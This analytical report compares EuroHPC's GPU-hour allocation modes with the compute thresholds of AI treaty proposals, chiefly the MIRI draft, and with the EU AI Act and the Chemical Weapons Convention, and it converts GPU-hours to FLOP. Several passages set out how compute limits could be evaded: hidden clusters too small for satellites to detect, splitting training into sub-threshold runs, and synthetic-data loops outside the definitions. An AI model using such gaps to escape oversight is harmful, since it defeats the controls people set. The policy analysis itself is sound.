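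According to HPC Vega's *EuroHPC Access*, users whose proposals have been approved must send a signed data protection agreement and a login key before the Slovenian centre opens their account. Because this happens after the decision, it doesn't affect which projects the reviewers choose.

The call pages for Playground and AI for Science do not mention security screening or compliance with the AI Act. These pages are summaries, though, and EuroHPC may cover these subjects in the Terms of Reference for its calls or in the Access Policy, which set out the detailed conditions.

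### Merit and danger

An authority that enforces a FLOP threshold needs to know how much computation a planned training run involves. It may also want to know what capabilities the developer expects the model to have and how the developer will test its safety. EuroHPC's public descriptions of its applications include none of this, though the full forms may require more. The forms may change soon, because EuroHPC was moving to a new application platform in late 2026.

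The missing FLOP figure is the easiest of these gaps to fill. EuroHPC knows which machine a project will use and for how many GPU-hours, so it can calculate the most computation the project could do. It can't work out a model's capabilities this way. One startup might train a model that summarises insurance claims, while another with an identical allocation trains one that finds security flaws in software.

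Even if a form did ask about dangerous capabilities, it's unclear how EuroHPC could use the answer, because none of the published merit criteria concerns harm. A worrying answer could count against a project mainly through the general condition that AI be trustworthy and ethical, which is no stricter for 2 million GPU-hours than for 5,000.

EuroHPC did ask about model size in one competition, but only to exclude small models. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC and the European Commission launched in February 2026, offered one project up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for a year. According to Granted AI's *EuroHPC AI Factory Access*, a model needed a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters to qualify, and the aim was to produce open models for wide use in Europe.

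Training compute depends on how much data the developer uses as well as on model size, so that minimum does not measure it. The challenge also favoured Mixture-of-Experts designs, in which only some of the parameters process each piece of text, so the total parameter count can greatly overstate the computation. Even so, EuroHPC made a very large model a condition of entry, whereas under a treaty with compute thresholds it would be a reason for caution or even prohibition.

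As requests grow, EuroHPC checks more carefully whether a project deserves its computing hours and, at least in science, whether its software can use them well. Nothing in the published criteria suggests that it also checks more carefully for danger. Merit review can't fill that gap, because a dangerous project may have great merit. The startup whose model finds security flaws could score very well on innovation and impact because the model is so capable, and a dull, harmless chatbot might be turned down.

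## How do treaties and laws separate permitted, notified and prohibited activity?

EuroHPC's reviewers judge whether a project deserves its computing hours, but an agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to sort training runs by the harm they might lead to. No such agreement is in force, and MIRI has written the most detailed draft. Governments already apply the EU's AI Act and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which divide activity into tiers in quite different ways.

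### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined in the paper as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and update definitions day to day. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

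The thresholds have not changed since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them. Scher and colleagues published a shorter version of the paper in conference proceedings that July, and MIRI had listed no newer draft by September.

Article IV classifies training runs by the number of FLOP they use. Below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a company can train a model without oversight or approval. Article VIII still restricts the company's research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable.

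Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, and France has joined the agreement. The run would then go through these steps:

1. France reports the run to the Technical Body before it starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. The Technical Body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, either at the training site or over a secure channel. If they don't get enough access to the data, the body can refuse the run for that reason alone.
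3. Inspectors representing the United States and China come to the site. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains.
4. Both sets of inspectors approve the run in writing, and only then may training begin. Either side can withhold approval or require changes.

The duty to report falls on the state, so France would need a domestic law to obtain the company's code and data. The company would also depend on two foreign governments, neither of which has to explain a refusal under Article IV.

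The "Monitored Threshold" tier requires prior approval, although its name suggests that the company can start training while someone watches. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of treaty proposals, also labels this tier a monitoring regime. The approval requirement is strict because Article IV gives the inspectors no deadline and does not treat silence as consent, so a run could wait indefinitely.

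The finished agreement therefore has no tier in which a developer gives notice and then goes ahead. In MIRI's sketch of the path to adoption, however, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance at an early stage, before any binding limits.

After a run is approved, the Technical Body can still monitor it and request checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order the company to pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, including ones that have shown no problems.

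The draft prohibits training above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. No authority can recall the downloaded copies, so Scher and colleagues limit how much further training anyone may do on them.

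People could keep using the old models as before. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper that builds on the same regime, justifies this on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. That would still have to be true when the agreement took effect. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, Scher and colleagues say, governments would also have to control inference, which would be far more invasive.

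The Technical Body can authorise exceptions to the prohibition, called carveouts, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. A carveout might let a carmaker exceed 10^24 FLOP under oversight, or give it a presumption of approval between the two thresholds. A model's purpose therefore matters under the draft, but only for these exceptions.

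### The limit of 16 chips

Article V also adds a limit on hardware, because nobody can tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run has used. States would have to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a facility they have declared to the Technical Body and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

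States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The definition lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so it would cover all of EuroHPC's machines.

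The limit of 16 restricts how quickly an undeclared cluster can train a model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. That is about 2,800 GPU-hours, fewer than EuroHPC gives a Playground project. A company with such a cluster could therefore cross the Monitored Threshold in just over a week, and inspectors would know only if the company told them. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a prohibited run impractical.

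Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

At the same assumed speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and the 100 chips in the container would take four months. Clusters that satellites may miss could therefore easily reach the Strict Threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 is based on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, inspectors would have to find most small clusters through sales records, informants and states' own declarations. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

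### Why the draft counts FLOP

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement sets limits in FLOP, although the researchers would rather limit what a model can do. A model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP in advance. FLOP also correlate reasonably well with capability and closely with cost, so it is hard to cross a high threshold by accident.

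They chose 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not reach it through normal use of their computers. Models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless. They had less evidence for the upper limit, since nobody knows how much training it takes to produce superintelligence. They compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, so they set the limit below the training compute of the leading models of the time. The openly available 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars.

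MIRI calls this choice a gamble because 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts.

Other proposals set different limits, according to a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Those by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it only above 10^27. The proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues prohibits training above 10^25 and has no lower tier. The 10^27 threshold is a thousand times MIRI's threshold for prohibition.

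Such a wide spread suggests the limits depend more on each author's caution than on measurement. A high limit is much easier to police, because 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But a limit of 10^27 FLOP would also permit a training run with about 200 times the compute used for gpt-oss-120B.

### Objection: algorithms improve

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the FLOP needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without telling anyone.

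Progress may be much faster. The title of a December 2025 post by MIRI suggests that catch-up progress, roughly the fall in the cost of matching earlier models' capabilities, "might actually be 60× per year". At that rate, the same hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months.

The draft responds by slowing algorithmic progress. Article VIII restricts the research that produces it, and the whitelist keeps new techniques out of approved runs. The Technical Body can also test models trained between the two thresholds to see whether they are becoming more capable. Its Director-General can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. An emergency change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it.

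This reply is coherent, but it makes the FLOP limits depend on a research ban, which is more controversial and harder to enforce than the limits themselves. The whitelist applies only above 10^22 FLOP, so someone could use an illicit algorithm in smaller runs. MIRI accepts this as a second risk. Lowering the thresholds would also make enforcement harder, because more small clusters could then violate them, and the smallest clusters are the hardest to find.

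### Objection: models gain capability after training

A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) argues that rapid growth in this use of inference would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. GovAI's version of the report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, more cautiously says it would "potentially undermine" such measures. A limit on training achieves little if a company can train a model with 10^24 FLOP and then make up for the missing capability with longer answers.

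Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this against published benchmark results. He found that scores rise as models generate more text per problem, but the gains shrink and eventually stop. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of inference. On graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300 tokens.

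That is about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't quite match his own data. Either way, a company willing to pay can make up for a tenfold shortage of training, but probably not a thousandfold one, which was Ord's more alarming case. Ruiloba Portilla did this work on a MIRI fellowship, mentored by one of the draft's authors, so it isn't an independent check, and he describes parts of the analysis as naive.

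Ruiloba Portilla finds the evidence for Ord's second argument harder to dismiss. A developer could have a model think at length about many problems, collect the best answers, and train a new model of similar size on them. Repeating the cycle might produce much better models without any large training run. The cost of generating such data is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running one standard set of tests at a fixed level of performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year. He can't tell from his data whether any company has made this loop work.

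The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP caps the training stage of each cycle, but not the inference that produces the data.

### Objection: nobody agrees how to count

Two people can count the FLOP in the same training run differently because chips can calculate with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are faster but less precise. The draft uses either the total operations in the developer's chosen format or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Developers therefore can't lower their count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

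Deciding which computations count towards the total is harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training, the main run, or also post-training and inference. The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and large searches for better training settings.

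The limits apply to each run, but neither the definitions nor Article IV defines when successive runs on one model count as one. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, stop, and continue a month later with another 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Inspectors could reasonably count this as a single run, but the text is unclear.

The other gap concerns the loop that worries Ord. Generating training data doesn't change a model's parameters, so most of that computation seems to fall outside the definition. The EU's AI Act handles this better because it counts the cumulative computation behind a model, and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, expressly include synthetic data generation.

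MIRI concedes that FLOP accounting needs more work. But disputes over counting matter less than the other two objections, because negotiators could settle most of these disputes with a longer annex.

### A single threshold with a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a lighter arrangement, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It has one compute threshold, and they leave the number to AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Development below the threshold stays free of the treaty's audits. Above it, a developer has to accept three kinds of audit:

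- The institutes or other public bodies test the model itself at intervals during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private firms can check the developer's information security.
- Private firms can also check how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must ensure that development pauses. The treaty is "conditional" because a halt depends on what the auditors find. It sets no size at which training becomes illegal, and the recommendations don't state that a developer needs consent before starting. Unlike some other proposals, it has no exemption for an international research institute.

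This avoids the risk MIRI takes in relying on a fixed number and would stop far fewer harmless projects. But it relies on tests that detect danger in time, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as an immature science. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every harmful use. The UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

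The two proposals differ mainly in who bears that uncertainty. Under the MIRI draft, a large run is illegal because nobody can show beforehand that it is safe. Under the conditional treaty, a developer can proceed until the institutes lose confidence. The institutes may require the developer to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level, which would shift some of the burden back to the developer. A pause partway through training would help only if tests revealed the dangerous capability before someone stole or used the model.

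### Notification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a notification tier. As adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A model with such capabilities is classed as having systemic risk. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will.

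Companies plan their computing well ahead, so they will often know before training ends that a model is large enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk. They don't have to stop training and wait for the Commission's answer. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

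Notification also obliges the provider to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These checks take place after the training run rather than before it.

The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 to help companies decide whether they have a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model that exceeds the figure but only transcribes speech may not count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models mainly have to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They don't have to notify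 anyone until they reach the higher threshold.

The MIRI draft restricts training at much smaller scales than the Act does. A model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP needs paperwork in the EU, but under the draft it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The Act's notification duty begins at ten times the compute at which the draft prohibits training. The gap is similar for fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 33 times the draft's limit on post-training.

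The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it doesn't make any amount of training compute illegal. It also exempts models used only for scientific research, whereas under the MIRI draft a university would need the same approval as a company unless it obtained an exemption.

The United States had a similar rule to the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Scholefield and colleagues note that proposals for international agreements generally set much lower thresholds than the EU and US rules, in one case as low as 10^21 FLOP.

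### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and covers nearly every country, is a working example of graded control. It bans chemical weapons outright, but many of their ingredients also have peaceful uses in medicine, plastics or ink. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and sets quantities for each schedule.

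Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 lists some less common toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that factories produce in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. The amounts below come from the Convention's Verification Annex and are per facility or plant per year.

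| Chemicals | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A further category covers most other organic chemicals, with declarations for plant sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year.

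Schedules 2 and 3 require notification. A factory tells its national authority what it plans to make, and the state includes this in a yearly declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If the factory's plans change, the state must declare the additional activity at least five days before it begins. The Organisation does not have to approve the activity, but its inspectors may visit larger plants to check that the declarations are true.

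Schedule 1 is closer to prior approval. States may make these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no state may hold more than one tonne in total. A laboratory needs its own government's approval to make more than 100 grams a year, and it cannot make more than 10 kilograms unless it is the state's single designated facility. The national authority makes this decision, whereas foreign inspectors would make it under the MIRI draft.

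The declaration threshold for phosgene is 300,000 times the one for sarin, because a gram of sarin is far more dangerous. A FLOP threshold applies equally to all models, except where the Technical Body has granted a carveout. The Convention also guards against evasion of its limits by banning the production of any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, in any quantity, even if the chemical appears on no schedule.

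Scher and colleagues use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for other parts of their draft, including short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites and the declaration of production facilities, of which states have declared 97. Copying the Convention's schedules, which list controlled chemicals, would be harder. Chemists can list sarin because its effects are known before a factory makes it and are the same from batch to batch, but nobody can yet describe a dangerous AI model that precisely before training it.

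Lists can also be slow to change. States first amended the schedules in 2019, after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, and the new entries took effect in 2020. A FLOP threshold left unchanged for those two years would lose most of its meaning at the faster of the two estimates of algorithmic progress.

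## Where do the access modes fall on a treaty's compute scale?

EuroHPC measures projects in GPU-hours and the MIRI draft measures training runs in FLOP, so comparing the two requires a conversion:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Peak speed is the operations per second that the manufacturer quotes for the chip. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Companies can estimate their training compute with this formula or with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Either way, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

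### From GPU-hours to FLOP

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

A Playground allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours then comes to 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, at which training starts to need prior approval. The Fast Lane maximum of 50,000 GPU-hours comes to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval. The usual Large Scale maximum of 2,400,000 GPU-hours comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the Strict Threshold, above which the draft prohibits training. A run on H100s would cross the Monitored Threshold at about 6,940 GPU-hours and the Strict Threshold at about 694,000.

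The calculation by Scher and colleagues for a cluster of 16 H100s implies 3.57 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, two and a half times the figure above. The difference is mainly because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Their assumptions are reasonable for estimating the most a hidden cluster could do, but many ordinary projects will be slower.

The type of chip matters even more. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) reports that EuroHPC's machines use a mix of Nvidia A100s, H100s and H200s and AMD MI250Xs. The A100, an older chip, peaks at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) gives 383 trillion for the MI250X, which LUMI uses. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.

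The table gives the maximum FLOP each allocation could provide and what the MIRI draft would require for a single run of that size. "Free" means the run needs no approval.

| Chip, number format, utilisation | FLOP per GPU-hour | Playground (5,000 GPU-hours) | Fast Lane maximum (50,000) | Large Scale maximum (2,400,000) | GPU-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP | GPU-hours to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
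| A100, 16-bit, 40% | 4.5 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^21, free | 2.2 × 10^22, approval | 1.1 × 10^24, prohibited | 22,300 | 2,230,000 |
| MI250X, 16-bit, 40% | 5.5 × 10^17 | 2.8 × 10^21, free | 2.8 × 10^22, approval | 1.3 × 10^24, prohibited | 18,100 | 1,810,000 |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 1.44 × 10^18 | 7.2 × 10^21, free | 7.2 × 10^22, approval | 3.5 × 10^24, prohibited | 6,940 | 694,000 |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% (Scher and colleagues) | 3.57 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^22, approval | 1.8 × 10^23, approval | 8.6 × 10^24, prohibited | 2,800 | 280,000 |

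### A coincidental match

In the first three rows, the access modes seem to match the treaty's tiers. Under the treaty, Playground projects would be unrestricted, the largest Fast Lane project would need approval, and the largest Large Scale project would be illegal. There is no sign that EuroHPC or MIRI considered the other's numbers. EuroHPC chose its limits to suit startups, while MIRI chose its thresholds out of caution about superintelligence.

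The match also depends on which treaty we use. Two of the other proposals require a licence only above 10^25 FLOP. An H100 project would need 6.9 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation to reach that, so none of the industrial allocations would need a licence. But one proposal has a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which even a Playground project on A100s could exceed.

Even with MIRI's thresholds, the match is poor for projects below the maximum, because Large Scale covers two tiers. On H100s, a request for 600,000 GPU-hours could allow a training run of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the two inspecting governments might approve. A request for 800,000 could allow a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which they could not approve without a carveout. EuroHPC would send both requests to the same panel, which would apply the same criteria.

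The same number of GPU-hours can also fall in different tiers on different machines. According to the National Competence Centre in HPC, Leonardo has A100s and MareNostrum 5 has chips from the H100's generation. Suppose a startup gets 15,000 GPU-hours through Fast Lane. At 40% utilisation, it could do at most 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP on Leonardo, which is below the Monitored Threshold. On MareNostrum 5 it could do 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP and would need approval. Similarly, a run using a million GPU-hours could need approval on Leonardo and be prohibited on MareNostrum 5.

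The startup can also change tiers without changing machines. If it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on H100s and keeps the same utilisation, its Playground allocation provides 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^21. The Commission counts operations equally in any number format, and the MIRI draft would also count the higher total. The format makes no difference to EuroHPC, because the startup uses 5,000 GPU-hours either way.

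A chip only 40% faster than the H100 would also lift a Playground allocation above the Monitored Threshold. EuroHPC could avoid this by setting a different GPU-hour limit for each machine, but it would have to revise the limits with every upgrade.

For firms that adapt an existing model, the draft sets a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. Reaching it takes about 69,400 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which is slightly more than the Large Scale minimum and about 3% of the maximum. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it takes 28,000 GPU-hours, which a firm can get through Fast Lane. Many startups would rather fine-tune someone else's model than train their own, so this may be the relevant limit for them.

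The scientific modes provide more compute. AI for Science projects get about 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 × 10^22 to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, depending on the chip. A single run that used a project's whole allocation would always need approval. EuroLingua-GPT's 8.8 million H100-hours were enough for a single run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13 times the Strict Threshold and above the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

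### How LUMI counts a GPU-hour

The conversion is only correct if everyone means the same thing by a GPU, and on LUMI they don't. Each MI250X module contains two dies, separate pieces of silicon that each work as a processor. According to LUMI's *GPU nodes*, software treats each die as its own GPU, so a server with four modules appears to have eight GPUs.

For accounting, however, LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as one whole module for one hour, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. The peak of 383 trillion operations per second is also for a whole module, so the MI250X row of the table uses the right unit for LUMI's allocations.

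Researchers sometimes count dies instead of modules. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a paper on how different kinds of web text affect language models, reports 10,752 GPU-hours for each model trained on LUMI. Each training run used 16 nodes for 84 hours, which LUMI would count as 5,376 GPU-hours. The reported figure would be enough for a Fast Lane project, but LUMI's figure only slightly exceeds a Playground allocation. Multiplying the reported hours by a whole module's speed would give twice the correct FLOP.

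A treaty authority could prevent this mistake by defining the unit for each type of chip. It could also ask for the number of nodes and the running time, which are less ambiguous.

### TildeOpen, a real model trained on LUMI

We can test the formula's compute estimate against an actual training run. The Latvian language technology company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages, on LUMI in 2025. Tilde had won 2 million GPU-hours in the 2024 AI Grand Challenge and says they were specifically for this model. It has also published enough detail to estimate the training FLOP without using GPU-hours.

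*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and that Tilde trained it on 2 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Tilde also lists 450,000 training steps of 4,718,592 tokens each, which makes 2.12 trillion tokens and raises the estimate to 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. With either figure, the run would need prior approval under the MIRI draft but would be well below the Strict Threshold.

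The GPU-hour formula gives a different answer, because at 40% utilisation the full award of 2 million GPU-hours is worth 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who looked only at the award would conclude that Tilde was planning a prohibited run. In 2024, before the main training run began, Kanepajs and colleagues estimated 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP by assuming that the chips would run at peak speed throughout. That was similar to their figure for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the actual run used about an eighth as much, which is much closer to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

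There are two reasons for the gap:

- Tilde didn't use the whole award for this run. Bergmanis and colleagues report about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or 75% of it.
- The chips ran well below their peak speed. Dividing 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP by 1.5 million gives 2.4 × 10^17 per GPU-hour, or about 17% of the peak.

The 17% utilisation figure assumes that Bergmanis and colleagues counted their 1.5 million hours per MI250X module. If they counted per die, utilisation would be about 35%, but this seems unlikely. On the 768 modules they used, a third of the training would take 27 days if the total is in module-hours, or 14 days if it is in die-hours. Tilde (2025) announced the start of training on 15 March and reported on 15 April that a third was complete. That month is closer to 27 days, although the company also lost some time to bugs and to waiting for GPUs.

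Other runs suggest that 40% utilisation is too high an estimate for a typical project, though the evidence is patchy. The training runs in *Register Always Matters* reached about 14% on LUMI. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, trained 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, budgeting about 3,000 GPU-hours for each. If each run used its whole budget, utilisation was about 31%.

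The results on Nvidia chips are similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, has figures for two large open models:

- Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters and 6.1 trillion tokens, took about 1.376 million H100-hours, which works out at 24% utilisation.
- Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, took about 6 million hours on H200s, or 30%.

The reported hours may include restarts or later training stages, so the chips may have run faster than this during the main run. But an authority that knows only the total hours needs the average over all of them. At 24%, an H100 project would need almost 12,000 GPU-hours to cross the Monitored Threshold and about 1.2 million to cross the Strict Threshold.

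No single utilisation figure will work for every project. If an authority assumes a high figure, it will overestimate the compute used by runs like Tilde's and may refuse them. If it assumes 17%, an efficient developer could do more than twice the expected FLOP in the same hours. The authority would do better to ask developers for the planned number of parameters and tokens, which Tilde could have given before training started, and use the GPU-hours to check that the plan is possible.

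### Why an allocation is only an upper limit

An allocation limits how large a run can be, but it doesn't show how large the run was or whether there was one. Some projects don't use all their hours. Under a LUMI rule based on a EuroHPC JU decision, Regular and Extreme Scale projects that have used 40% or less of their allocation after six months have it cut to 60% of the original amount (LUMI, 2026). Industrial projects are exempt, so a startup could leave most of its hours unused without losing them.

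LUMI can also charge a project for chips the project doesn't use. On the main GPU section, users have to reserve whole nodes, so a team that runs a job on one die for an hour is charged four GPU-hours for half a GPU-hour of computing. On the sections where users can reserve single dies, LUMI charges extra GPU-hours if a job needs a lot of memory.

A project can divide its hours among many runs. OpenEuroLLM and a partner project trained 38 models, one per language, on a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each. The total was about 114,000 GPU-hours, which a company would have to request through Large Scale. The 38 runs add up to about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, almost five times the Monitored Threshold. But each run used about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, so none would need approval under the draft if inspectors counted them separately.

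Some computing time goes to work that doesn't produce a finished model. In 2025, OpenEuroLLM received another 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI, through a Finnish call, for "essential experimentation". The Commission's guidelines exclude much of this work from a model's training compute, including tests of finished models and exploratory research done only to inform the developers. They do count compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards.

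An allocation also limits only the work done with that allocation. A company can train a model with several awards, or start on a EuroHPC machine and continue on its own chips. By mid-2025 Tilde had received two more awards for TildeOpen, one of 140,000 GPU-hours on LUMI for instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and one of 1.2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER to adapt the model for uses such as business search.

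At 40% utilisation, the LUMI award provides about 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the draft's post-training limit. JUPITER has much faster chips, from the H100's generation, so that award provides about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17 times the limit. Nothing suggests that Tilde planned to use the whole JUPITER award for one run. But to find the model's total training compute, an authority would have to add up the work done under all three awards, on two machines with different chips.

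## Does heavier review for larger projects carry over to a treaty?

EuroHPC sorts AI projects by size, lets small ones through quickly and saves its experts' time for large ones. A treaty authority would need to do something similar. It could borrow EuroHPC's procedure if the reasons the procedure works still hold when the aim is to prevent harm.

Treaty proposals have used other models. Scher and colleagues take their precedents for limits on training from arms control, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Neither treaty involved reviewing a steady stream of private applicants.

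Two of their other suggestions come closer to EuroHPC. They recommend "governing through the cloud", an idea from Lennart Heim and colleagues in which companies that rent out computing act as intermediaries for regulators. They also imagine that countries might pool resources early on, so that each can benefit from AI without a complete programme of its own. EuroHPC is both a provider of computing and a pooled resource, though it does not rent computing to startups. But neither suggestion uses the rules for allocating machine time as a template for permission.

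### The case for the analogy

The analogy needs four premises, and EuroHPC's rules support some of them much better than others.

A developer can state the size of a project before work starts, and EuroHPC relies on this by requiring each applicant to request a number of GPU-hours. The estimates are usable but rough. Tilde, for example, used about 75% of the hours it had won for its main training run. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and these properties are why many researchers want to base rules on it. EuroHPC needs only the last two, because it has to count hours and keep out anyone it hasn't admitted, but never has to detect a user who hasn't applied.

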